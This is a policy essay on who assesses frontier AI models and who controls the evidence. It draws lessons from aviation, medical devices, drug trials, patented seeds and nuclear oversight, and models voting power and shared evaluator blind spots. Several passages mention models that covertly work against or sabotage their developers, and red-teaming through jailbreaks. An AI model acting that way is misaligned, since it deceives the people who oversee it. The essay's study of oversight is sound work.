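The choice of assessor contributed to the failures in the MAX case. A rejection by Boeing's authorised employees would have delayed their own employer's schedule, and several of them withheld safety concerns from the FAA. An outside engineer would have had less to fear from Boeing's managers, but might never have heard of the simulator test and would still have lacked documents on the redesign. Missing information was probably the larger cause, and the FAA made it worse by not passing on what its flight-test staff knew to the engineers who needed it.

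PIP hid the most important fact from its assessor, TÜV, and the rules did not require TÜV to look for it. None of the rulings described here depended on whether PIP chose TÜV for its leniency, and another notified body doing the legal minimum could have missed the fraud too. A manufacturer's power to choose its assessor matters more for checks beyond that minimum. A notified body that made surprise visits when its competitors did not would have risked losing clients, so it took a binding rule to make all of them do it.

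AI evaluators resemble notified bodies more than Boeing's designees, because they are outside organisations that the developer selects. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would resemble notified bodies even more closely, since the government would license them. AI evaluators also share the FAA's problem with MCAS, because the developer controls much of the information they need to decide what to examine. Surprise inspections could help check claims about records, such as whether a company's monitoring ran all week. The comparison fails in other ways. The FAA delegates its own power and can take it back, as it did in 2019, whereas no American agency has a general power to approve AI models before release. An inspector can compare silicone with a chemical specification, but evaluators have no agreed test for whether a model works covertly against its developers. Aircraft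 designs also change slowly, while a developer can update a model within days of its assessment. Ruptured implants eventually led inspectors to PIP's factory, but if a model sabotaged its developers' work unnoticed, there would be no similar visible failure to investigate.

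## Control of safety data in medicines, patented seeds and nuclear power

Boeing and PIP kept important facts from the people who checked their products. A company can also tell its assessor everything and still control what everyone else learns. The American medicines regulator received full results for trials of new antidepressants, while doctors read a selection that made the drugs look better. Makers of patented seeds used licence terms to decide which experiments scientists could do. Nuclear power companies share detailed safety reports with each other and with their regulator on condition that the public does not see them. The companies say this secrecy makes the reports more honest.

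### What doctors read about 74 antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and state in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and give the FDA the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse themselves. This prevents the company from quietly dropping a failed trial or replacing the planned measure with a more favourable one.

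Articles in medical journals, where doctors usually read about drugs, had no such check. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the published articles. For the eight older drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, so a more complete record existed but few doctors could have consulted it.

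| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as a success against that view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journals presented 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, as successes, while the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials, or 51%, successful. Unpublished trials, like the reports missing from the hypothetical AI repository, explain about half of this gap. If journals had left out the same 23 trials but reported the others as the FDA judged them, 37 of the 51, or 73%, would have looked positive.

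The other half came from the 11 articles that presented unsuccessful trials as successful. In those trials, the drug did not do significantly better than a placebo on the planned main measure. Nine articles omitted that result, two played it down, and all 11 presented a more favourable result as if it were the main finding.

The researchers also compared how much the drugs helped. On average, patients on the drugs did better than patients on a placebo by 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third more. The benefit was larger in the journals for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. The drugs did help, but the journals exaggerated the benefit, which matters to doctors because they have to weigh it against side effects.

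Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them, so the missing trials are weaker evidence of concealment by companies than they seem from the numbers. Journals are harder to blame for the switched results, because the people who write an article normally decide which result to put first. Selective reporting also extends beyond antidepressants. The literature review *Reporting bias in medical research* found it in 40 medical conditions.

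### Trial registers and the European publication policy

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of clinical trials, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

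*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 to see whether reporting had improved. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported 7 of the other 15 trials (47%), compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. (The first study counted 3 of 36.) The average exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

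Six of the remaining eight trials never appeared in a journal, and five of those six tested the drug vilazodone. The other two appeared together in one article. The article used a different method of accounting for patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result significant. It reported the separate, non-significant results on the fifth page of the results section and left them out of the abstract.

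The follow-up's list of trials offers some support for registration. All 22 trials listed with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one did not. This doesn't prove that registration made the difference, because the unregistered trials may have been older, and one company's decisions about vilazodone account for most of the unpublished ones. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement but acknowledge that lawsuits and critical research might have brought much of it without them.

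Compliance with the American rules was still poor when the follow-up appeared in January 2022. Over $5 billion in fines had accrued under the 2007 law, but the government had not collected them, apparently for lack of political will. Many journals that supported advance registration still published trials registered late or not at all. More than 300 journals offered a stronger remedy, in which editors decide whether to accept a study before it begins, but few of the major medical journals had adopted it.

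Under a policy in force since 2015, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. It published the first reports in October 2016 and suspended nearly all publication in 2018 as it prepared to leave London after the Brexit vote. It resumed in 2023, beginning with medicines that contained new active substances.

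This policy needs less cooperation from companies than a register does, because they must submit the reports to get approval. Its weak point is the agency's own capacity, as the five-year interruption showed. It also doesn't cover trials of drugs that companies abandon before applying for approval.

### Seeds that scientists could buy but not study

Turner and colleagues could count the missing results because the FDA had a list of the trials. The makers of genetically modified seeds had more effective control because they could prevent a study from starting.

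More than half of the corn that American farmers planted in 2008 contained genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which make the plant poisonous to certain insects. To buy this seed, customers had to sign an agreement printed on a tag attached to the bag. *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010) explains that buyers promised not to use the seed for research. Public scientists had previously been free to buy and test any seed, pesticide or fertiliser on the market, but they now needed the manufacturer's permission to test crops already planted on millions of acres.

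Universities had to negotiate each agreement separately, which was slow and expensive. A scientist who got an unexpected result had to ask permission again before following it up. Comparisons between brands were especially easy to stop, because every manufacturer had to agree and any of them could withdraw its seed if the results began to look bad. Many scientists avoided proposing such experiments because they could not promise a funder that they would finish.

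The licences also affected the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that produce their own pesticide and relies on panels of outside scientists for advice. The EPA excluded people with ties to the industry from these panels. Signing a research agreement with a seed company could count as such a tie, so the EPA lost the advice of many of the people who knew most about the insects. AI evaluators face a milder version of this problem, because signing a contract to get access gives others a reason to doubt their independence.

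In February 2009, 26 corn-insect scientists from public institutions in 16 states protested to the EPA that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted" on many critical questions about the crops. The campaign group GMWatch reproduces their statement in *Corporate monopoly of science*. A version with 24 signatories from 17 states went to another EPA panel. It said the affected questions included the crops' performance and their effects on insects, and asked the EPA to make companies allow research by public scientists.

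The signatories withheld their names because they feared that companies would cut them off from research, according to *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*, a press report reprinted by the Cornucopia Institute. Several later agreed to be identified. Their spokesman, Elson Shields of Cornell University, complained that companies granted or refused permission based on how friendly they thought a scientist was to the technology, according to Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?*

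Seed companies had reason to be cautious, because they had invested heavily in the technology, competitors wanted to copy it, and opponents of modified crops were ready to publicise weak studies. Sappington and colleagues accept all of this, although they were campaigning for their own access. Their case about the restriction itself is strong, because the ban was printed on the tag for anyone to read. The damage is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the experiments that scientists never started, so a comparison like Turner's is impossible.

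### What the seed agreements opened

The statement, the press coverage that followed and questions at a panel convened by the National Academy of Sciences got the industry's attention. In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association brought company representatives and scientists together in Ames, Iowa, and drafted research principles. Two industry bodies approved them that September.

The scientists wanted the companies to remove the ban from the tag. The companies refused, but they promised multi-year agreements with whole universities and public research agencies. These agreements would override the tag and let scientists at those institutions do most kinds of research without asking permission for each experiment. The recommended list included comparisons of yield and effectiveness, animal-feeding studies, and research on how the crops affect pests and the environment.

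The principles did not address breeding with plants grown from the seed, analysing the genetic make-up of patented traits, improving those traits or developing new methods to detect them. They were also unclear about some of the research they did cover. For example, scientists may need to breed resistant insects to study how pests become resistant to a crop's toxin. Two large companies said informally that the wording allowed this, and two others said it did not.

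Antitrust law prevented the trade association from making its members follow the principles, so a single company that refused could still block a comparison of all the products on the market. Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (May 2010) reported that companies had made concessions but that researchers still found them reluctant to allow independent analysis. The principles were also written for public institutions, so they gave no obvious protection to an independent researcher who bought a bag of seed.

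AI developers' terms of use can restrict research in much the same way. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues want would work like the seed agreements, but would be more useful if they covered researchers without institutional backing.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission on the accident had called for higher standards across the industry. INPO's members include every operator of a nuclear power plant in the country, and the industry funds INPO entirely.

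INPO sends a team of inspectors to each plant, usually about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who are likely to recognise bad habits that someone outside the industry would miss. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 4, for a plant with significant operating problems. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the industry's chief executives hear about each other's performance at private meetings. An executive whose plant did badly must then face competitors who know that another serious accident could turn the public against all of them.

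Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers every American nuclear plant, considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. The operators jointly own the insurer, so they share the cost of damage at a badly run plant.

This gives INPO more influence than its lack of legal powers would suggest. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, also tightened its rules after that accident. It is therefore impossible to tell from the safety record alone how much INPO's inspections contributed, or whether keeping its ratings confidential helped.

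### The evidence that secrecy produces candour

A long court case partly tested the industry's argument. INPO also collects information about significant incidents at nuclear plants and writes reports on what caused them. It shared these reports with the NRC on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a consumer organisation, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued.

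To write good reports, INPO's analysts had to persuade plant staff to criticise themselves and their colleagues, because many incidents involved human error. INPO and the NRC argued that staff would be less frank if the public could read the reports. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the evidence for this claim was sworn statements by experienced officials from the two organisations. These officials knew the reporting system well, but they worked for the defendants and were predicting how other people would behave.

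The consumer group had two good objections. First, operators already had to send the NRC public reports about incidents, which often admitted human error, and the defendants conceded that what these reports did say was truthful. Second, the group argued that a worker would fear punishment by an employer more than public embarrassment, yet INPO's reports did not hide their sources from employers. INPO replied that its reports never led to discipline. The group offered no evidence about what would happen if the reports became public, so it cast doubt on the prediction without refuting it.

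Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for the NRC. He wrote that no amount of testimony could settle in advance whether the reports would become less candid. He was persuaded by the likely damage to cooperation, because INPO had stated that it would stop giving the NRC its reports voluntarily if they became public, and would resist any attempt to compel it. This was solid evidence of INPO's intentions, but INPO could choose to make its own prediction come true. Plant workers might have remained just as frank if the reports had been made public.

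In 1991 an appeal panel asked for better evidence, namely testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to speak to INPO. The full D.C. Circuit set that decision aside and ruled without such testimony in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that disclosing information provided voluntarily would make it harder to obtain in future, and held that the government may keep such commercial information confidential if the provider does not customarily release it. The vote was seven to four, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

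The decision therefore only weakly supports the claim that secrecy makes reports more candid. The majority focused on whether the NRC would continue to receive the reports, and its rule required no proof that publication would make them worse. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented, objecting that a company could now make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough.

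The consumer group had also warned that agencies and companies might use voluntary reporting to avoid public scrutiny. It alleged that the NRC had planned to demand much more information from operators until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether this was true, but replied that the Freedom of Information Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

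In 2019 the Supreme Court extended similar protection to information that companies must submit, if they keep it private and the government has assured them of confidentiality. An AI developer that volunteers information for the White House's model reviews could probably rely on the same exemption.

The industry's argument may still be right, because people often speak more freely in private and a detailed report on a mistake can be useful in a lawsuit. A proper test of it would compare what employees disclose under different promises of confidentiality. Comparing INPO's reports with the public reports on the same incidents would be a start, although INPO might have found more only because its analysts asked better questions.

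AI evaluators could run a small version of that test. They could tell some of a developer's employees that their answers would stay with the evaluators, tell others that their answers might appear anonymously in a public report, and then check both sets of answers against the company's logs. The groups would probably be small, but the result would be better evidence than a statement from the company that wants the secrecy.

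### Who could see the evidence and who could act

| Case | Who could see the evidence | Who could act on it | What led to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant trials | Companies and the FDA; doctors saw a selection | The FDA could refuse approval; doctors had to judge from the published trials | The journal editors' rule, the 2007 law, lawsuits and critical research |
| Patented seeds | Companies, and scientists with permission | The EPA could regulate the crops, but much of its evidence came from companies | The scientists' protest and press coverage |
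| INPO's incident reports | Operators and the NRC | Operators could fix their plants; the NRC could order changes | Three Mile Island led to INPO; the lawsuit did not open the reports |

The FDA's complete record stopped companies from hiding failed trials in their applications for approval, but it did not stop doctors from getting an exaggerated picture of the drugs. Nuclear secrecy probably did less harm of this kind, because the reports reached people who could repair a similar fault at another plant and a regulator that could intervene if they did not. The public still could not check whether either had acted. The seed licences caused the most basic problem because they stopped evidence from being collected, so neither the regulator nor the public could use it.

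Access to the drug and seed evidence improved after people outside the companies applied pressure. Journal editors had particularly strong leverage because drug companies wanted the prestige of publication and could not easily get it elsewhere. The insect scientists had less power individually, which is why most withheld their names, but the seed companies found it difficult to ignore a joint complaint to a regulator.

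Confidential exchange among AI developers is backed by less inspection and regulation than INPO's system. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not provide for inspectors to visit each member and rate its precautions, and the United States has no AI regulator with the NRC's power over licences. The country also has no equivalent of the FDA's list of trials, so a researcher trying to repeat Turner's comparison for AI could collect the published assessments but would have no complete record to compare them with.

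## How control over assessments concentrates influence

American seed companies had no power to regulate genetically modified crops, but their licences helped determine what the regulator could learn about those crops. Control over AI assessments could similarly let a few organisations steer oversight without holding public office. This argument depends on three premises: governments, customers and the public rely on assessments to oversee advanced AI; assessments rely on scarce resources that several assessors share, above all skilled people and access to unreleased models; and whoever controls these resources can shape the questions, delay or block the findings, and set standards that others must adopt.

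Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a similar warning on X on 13 September, the day after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. He welcomed the idea but added, "The key is that this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", according to Business Today's *‘If it’s not under human control, it’s not worth pursuing’*. The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026) reports that he wanted "broad representation across the ecosystem, countries, and fields, including academia". AFP took "this" to mean oversight, while The Tribune took it to mean governance. Either reading is reasonable, since Nadella had also supported efforts to make embedded evaluation "more than just talk". He has a commercial interest in a wide field, since the same post promotes Microsoft as offering customers a choice of AI systems.

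### Testing the premises

Oversight relies heavily on assessments because outsiders can rarely examine an advanced model thoroughly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, which American government researchers crash-test before publishing the data. But regulators also learn from accidents, employees and lawsuits. French inspectors discovered the PIP fraud because implants ruptured, and California's suit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents. Oversight depends most on assessments for failures that nobody would notice without looking for them, such as a model that covertly works against its developers.

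Only some assessments need scarce resources. Anyone can copy AISI's testing software, and a fairness audit may need little more than a large number of queries. An investigation of scheming needs specialists and, often, a model that the developer has not released. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that evaluators need legal protection and institutional legitimacy, which not all of them have. It describes the field as fragmented yet concentrated in well-resourced places, with few evaluators from the Global South. Developers could relieve the shortage of access much faster than the shortage of specialists, since few people have the skills but access is scarce largely because developers ration it.

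The developer's control begins with deciding whether an assessment takes place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies and found that commitments to outside audits were often discretionary. It credits G42, an Emirati AI company, and Anthropic with firm commitments to third-party reviews of compliance. Six companies have since made a promise in the White House Accord, but they could break it without legal penalty.

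Once a developer agrees to an assessment, it can influence the questions. OpenAI did this when it set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation covered. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research teams in its November programme. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A company with this power could exclude the researcher most likely to ask an awkward question, although it might also have a good security reason to reject someone.

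Control can also delay findings or keep them from the public. Epoch AI, for example, had to wait for permission to reveal that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath's problems. But a company with this power may not use it fully. OpenAI removed less from the Hugging Face report than its agreement allowed, and Apollo's head of research complained publicly about the limits on his team's access. Developers can also influence assessments without formally refusing anything. METR's investigators admitted that their need for good relations with developers had affected their judgement calls.

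The power to set standards may last longest. Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access and disclosure act as "soft law", which shapes what formal oversight can later demand. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI responded to criticism of its November terms by pointing out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and said it would share what it learns to help establish them. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for interview approaches Apollo, those terms require Apollo to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If other developers copy this arrangement, legislators may later see it as normal and an evaluator's request for private conversations as unusual.

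The risk of letting a gatekeeper control access to assessments depends on whether others can get the evidence another way and whether the gatekeeper's interests conflict with the public's. The FDA held the most complete record of antidepressant trials, and its control improved oversight because it could demand data that companies might have preferred to hide. Control over AI assessments is therefore most worrying when the gatekeeper benefits from a finding of little risk and nobody else can obtain the evidence.

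### Concentration among developers, evaluators, funders and governments

Developers have the strongest position because only they can supply their unreleased models. There are also so few developers that evaluators struggle to avoid depending on any one of them for income. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same, an evaluator would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. There are barely that many leading developers, and an evaluator could hardly work for all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other work. A large consulting firm can find other work more easily than a small nonprofit, so a rule meant to protect independence could favour firms like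 Accenture, which have their own commercial ties.

Established evaluators could become gatekeepers if they write the standards and decide who is competent. Bak-Coleman gives examples of how closely evaluators are connected. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work in the field. Such careers are common in a young profession and spread knowledge between organisations, but they also mean that people at different evaluators may have learned the job from the same people.

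Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies, according to Curi. Other candidates include businesses that already evaluate AI for clients, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Neither idea would clearly reduce the concentration of influence. A defence contractor, for example, would depend on government, and Musk's plan would leave all the evaluation to developers.

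Funders have less influence over any one report but more over which subjects get studied. Bak-Coleman points out that the effective altruism money behind many evaluators is nominally for existential risks and AI safety. An evaluator with such funding could report honestly on whether a model helps with bioweapons, and there might still be no money to examine whether the same model gives worse medical advice in some languages. A single pooled fund would have the same weakness if one board chose all the subjects.

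Concentrating control in government carries a different danger, that politics could influence the findings. The American testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

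The account relies on anonymous sources and does not report that anyone changed a finding, but it shows how quickly a public source of information can disappear when one government controls it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

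Reducing one kind of concentration can increase another, for example when an evaluator refuses developers' fees and comes to depend on a few donors. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision partly because this divides control among institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways. The argument is good, but private auditors who share donors, staff and methods divide control less than the same number of independent auditors would.

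### A voting example

Counting organisations or their votes can give a misleading picture of influence. In a hypothetical example, a board runs an assessment repository and votes on matters such as whether to release a report. Developers have four votes, government three, evaluators two and civil society one. Each group votes as a block, and a proposal needs six of the ten votes to pass.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often each member can change the result. A member's vote is decisive if a winning group would lose without it. The index is the share of all decisive votes that a member casts:

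*B*(member) = the member's decisive votes ÷ all members' decisive votes

It is calculated by listing every combination of groups with at least six votes and removing each group in turn. For example, developers, government and evaluators have nine votes together. Without the developers, the other two have five votes and lose, so the developers are decisive. Without the government six votes remain, and without the evaluators seven, so neither is decisive.

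| Groups in favour | Votes | Decisive groups | Decisive groups if developers have a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, government | 7 | Developers, government | Developers, government |
| Developers, evaluators | 6 | Developers, evaluators | Developers, evaluators |
| Developers, government, evaluators | 9 | Developers | Developers |
| Developers, government, civil society | 8 | Developers, government | Developers, government |
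| Developers, evaluators, civil society | 7 | Developers, evaluators | Developers, evaluators |
| Government, evaluators, civil society | 6 | All three | Proposal fails |
| All four | 10 | None | Developers |

Without a veto, developers cast five of the twelve decisive votes, government and evaluators three each, and civil society one. The government's extra vote gives it no more power than the evaluators have.

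A developer veto removes the only combination that could outvote the developers. It also makes their vote decisive when all four groups agree. Of the ten decisive votes under the veto, developers cast six, government two and evaluators two. Civil society still votes, but its vote can never change the result.

The board could accidentally give the developers a veto. If it raised the threshold from six votes to seven, perhaps to ensure that decisions had wide support, the developers could block any decision, because the other three groups have only six votes between them.

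| Group | Share of votes | Power with six votes needed | Power with six votes and a developer veto | Power with seven votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40% | 41.7% | 60% | 50% |
| Government | 30% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Evaluators | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Civil society | 10% | 8.3% | 0% | 10% |

The index treats every combination of groups as equally likely, but on a real board some combinations are more likely than others. Evaluators who need access to developers' models might usually vote with the developers. Together the two groups have six votes, so under the original rule they could pass any proposal even if the government and civil society opposed it. The index also leaves out who writes the proposals and who supplies the information the board sees.

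### Evaluators with the same blind spots

Several evaluators can all miss a problem that each had a good chance of finding. In a second invented illustration, three evaluators examine the same model, and each finds a certain flaw 60% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064), so at least one finds it 93.6% of the time.

Now suppose the three evaluators use the same method half the time. In those cases, they all find the flaw or all miss it, so they are no better than one evaluator. Their overall chance of finding the flaw is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.768, which means they miss it almost four times as often as three independent evaluators would.

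Hiring more evaluators of the same kind would help very little. Even an unlimited number would find the flaw at most 80% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1), whereas two fully independent evaluators would find it 84% of the time. A developer that wants a second opinion would gain more from an evaluator with different methods than from several similar ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how often real AI evaluators miss the same problems, but it is plausible that they do. Many tests of AI agents have looked only at the final result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that an agent might book the correct flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which evaluators would notice only if they examined every step. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models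 create software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so he has a reason to criticise the existing ones, but if he is right, those evaluations would all miss the same problem.

Evaluators may also rely on the same AI tools. Mother Jones reports that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If three teams gave the same transcripts to the same model, one error by that model could appear in all three reports. In an October essay about businesses that use AI, Nadella argued that no model should be responsible for checking its own work, and that using different models reduces the effect of one system's blind spots without removing every risk, according to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'*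 (2026).

Working closely with a company can have a similar effect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses government agencies' use of AI, warns that auditors based inside an agency may share the blind spots of the teams they review. Embedded evaluators face the same risk. They see more than outsiders do, but after four months on site they may also have adopted the company's assumptions about which problems are unlikely.

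OpenAI has said that it wants an assessment ecosystem with "diverse expertise and approaches", ITPro reports. Its four November evaluators have different specialities, but their assignments also largely differ, so most flaws will fall within the assignments of only one or two of them. The 93.6% in the illustration applies only if all three evaluators look for the same flaw. For their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues want several teams with "no shared dependencies" to verify a company's claims. This would be expensive, and evaluators could not fully achieve it if they all needed the developer's machines to reach its model.

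### The case for a central assessor

A single assessor could make better use of scarce specialists. A full audit needs experts on AI, security, biology and company governance, and few organisations employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that joint teams can blur who is accountable and struggle to keep quality consistent. They also worry that a small auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems because it could not afford a lawsuit. A large public body could bear that risk and would have one person clearly in charge.

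Money is a weaker reason to merge evaluators. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more. If three evaluators each audited five developers at $1 million per audit, the total would be $15 million, compared with $5 million for one evaluator. The extra $10 million is small beside the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity over five years. Paying for the extra audits would be much easier than finding people to do them.

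Centralising assessments improves security in some respects. If fewer people see a working method for getting past a biological safeguard, fewer can leak it. However, a central assessor would hold the secrets of every developer, so a single breach could expose them all. Companies may also fear that a shared auditor will pass on what it learns from them to other companies, even unintentionally.

A stronger reason for having a central assessor is that its results would be easier to compare. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for giving its four evaluators very different amounts of time and access, and such differences make their findings hard to compare. A central assessor could run the same tests on every developer's models under the same conditions. It could also recognise when a weakness in one company's model resembled one it had seen in another's.

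The best argument for a central assessor is that competing evaluators let a company choose the most lenient one, as some device makers could with notified bodies. In the illustration of three independent evaluators, suppose the developer sees all three reports and publishes only the most favourable. The public then learns of the flaw only if all three evaluators find it, which has a 21.6% chance of happening (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

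| Arrangement | Chance that the public learns of the flaw |
|---|---|
| One evaluator, report published | 60% |
| Three independent evaluators, all reports published | 93.6% |
| Three evaluators who share an outcome half the time, all reports published | 76.8% |
| Three independent evaluators, developer publishes the mildest report | 21.6% |

The same three evaluators can therefore be much better or much worse than one, depending on who decides which reports count. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to prevent this kind of shopping. Competition between evaluators would be far less dangerous if a rule required publication of every report, with redactions only for security. Without such a rule, a single honest assessor could well be better than several competing ones.

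A merged assessor would also have to perform very well to justify replacing several. To match three independent evaluators whose reports are all published, it would need to find the flaw 93.6% of the time. If the three shared many blind spots, it would need to find it only 76.8% of the time. Centralisation therefore reduces the chance of finding the flaw by less when the existing evaluators are very similar, though recruiting different evaluators would solve the problem of shared blind spots.

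*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a compromise in which each government agency would have its own auditors, independent watchdogs would check their work, and a central office would review only the systems with the greatest impact. The office would be modeled on the White House unit that reviews major regulations. If the same approach were applied to private developers, the central assessor would review only a few very capable models, and others would assess the rest. But CAISSI's recent experience is a reason to be careful about placing the central office so close to a president.

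### Which controls could be central

Letting one body hold a control is less risky if outsiders can check its decisions or carry on without it. A common report format meets both conditions, because everyone can see a bad template and evaluators can publish extra information alongside it. One body can also control shared testing software fairly safely, as long as others can copy and change it. A central register of every assessment that begins would be more useful than several partial ones, and its keeper would need little discretion. One body could also collect a levy and choose evaluators by lot, if it published the rules and held the draw in public.

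Accreditation is riskier because an accreditor can exclude a critic and call the decision a matter of competence. Brundage and colleagues would limit this danger in their proposed "auditor of auditors" by letting several governments appoint and remove board members, funding it from varied sources, and giving people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the board. The last safeguard depends on the voting rule. Government and civil society hold four of the ten votes on the hypothetical repository board, but developers and evaluators could together pass any measure without them.

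A central secure facility could protect models better than a dozen separate offices, but its operator could refuse entry to evaluators or watch which tests they run. An independent operator with published entry rules would be safer than a developer, although developers would still have to agree to place their models in the facility.

The most dangerous powers to give one organisation are choosing the questions, interpreting the evidence and deciding whether to publish, especially if it holds all three. Another team that can ask its own questions and publish the answers has a chance of exposing a mistake. But if one organisation decided what to ask about scheming and which answers to release, nobody outside it could tell a safe model from one it had never properly examined.

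## Ways to let more people take part in auditing

A second team that asks its own questions does not have to be made up of professional evaluators. Academics, security researchers, journalists and people harmed by an AI system can run tests, report flaws, read the results and the evidence behind them, or help decide what evaluators test and who gets access. Having one of these roles does not guarantee the others. For example, a volunteer who finds a jailbreak may never learn whether the developer fixed it.

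| Role | Mechanism | Who decides on admission | What happens after a refusal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Safe harbour | Nobody in advance, or a trusted university or nonprofit | An appeal, if the developer adopts the full proposal | Long use in computer security, little in AI |
| Running tests | Public red-teaming event | The organisers | Nothing formal | Large events in 2023 and 2024 |
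| Reporting flaws | Bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw | The developer | Usually nothing formal | In use, with few public results |
| Reading evidence | Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | The platform for public data, a regulator for internal data | A court case or a new application | A fine and a court order over public data; little yet on internal data |
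| Governing | Seats for affected groups | Whoever writes the body's rules | Depends on the rules | Only proposals for AI assessment |

### Safe harbours for people who run tests

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. They also reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

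Such rules also influence what people study. Researchers often chose Meta's Llama models because they could download them and had no account to lose. Some of their colleagues preferred milder attacks to ones that might get them into trouble. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with their research, so it may understate how many gave up.

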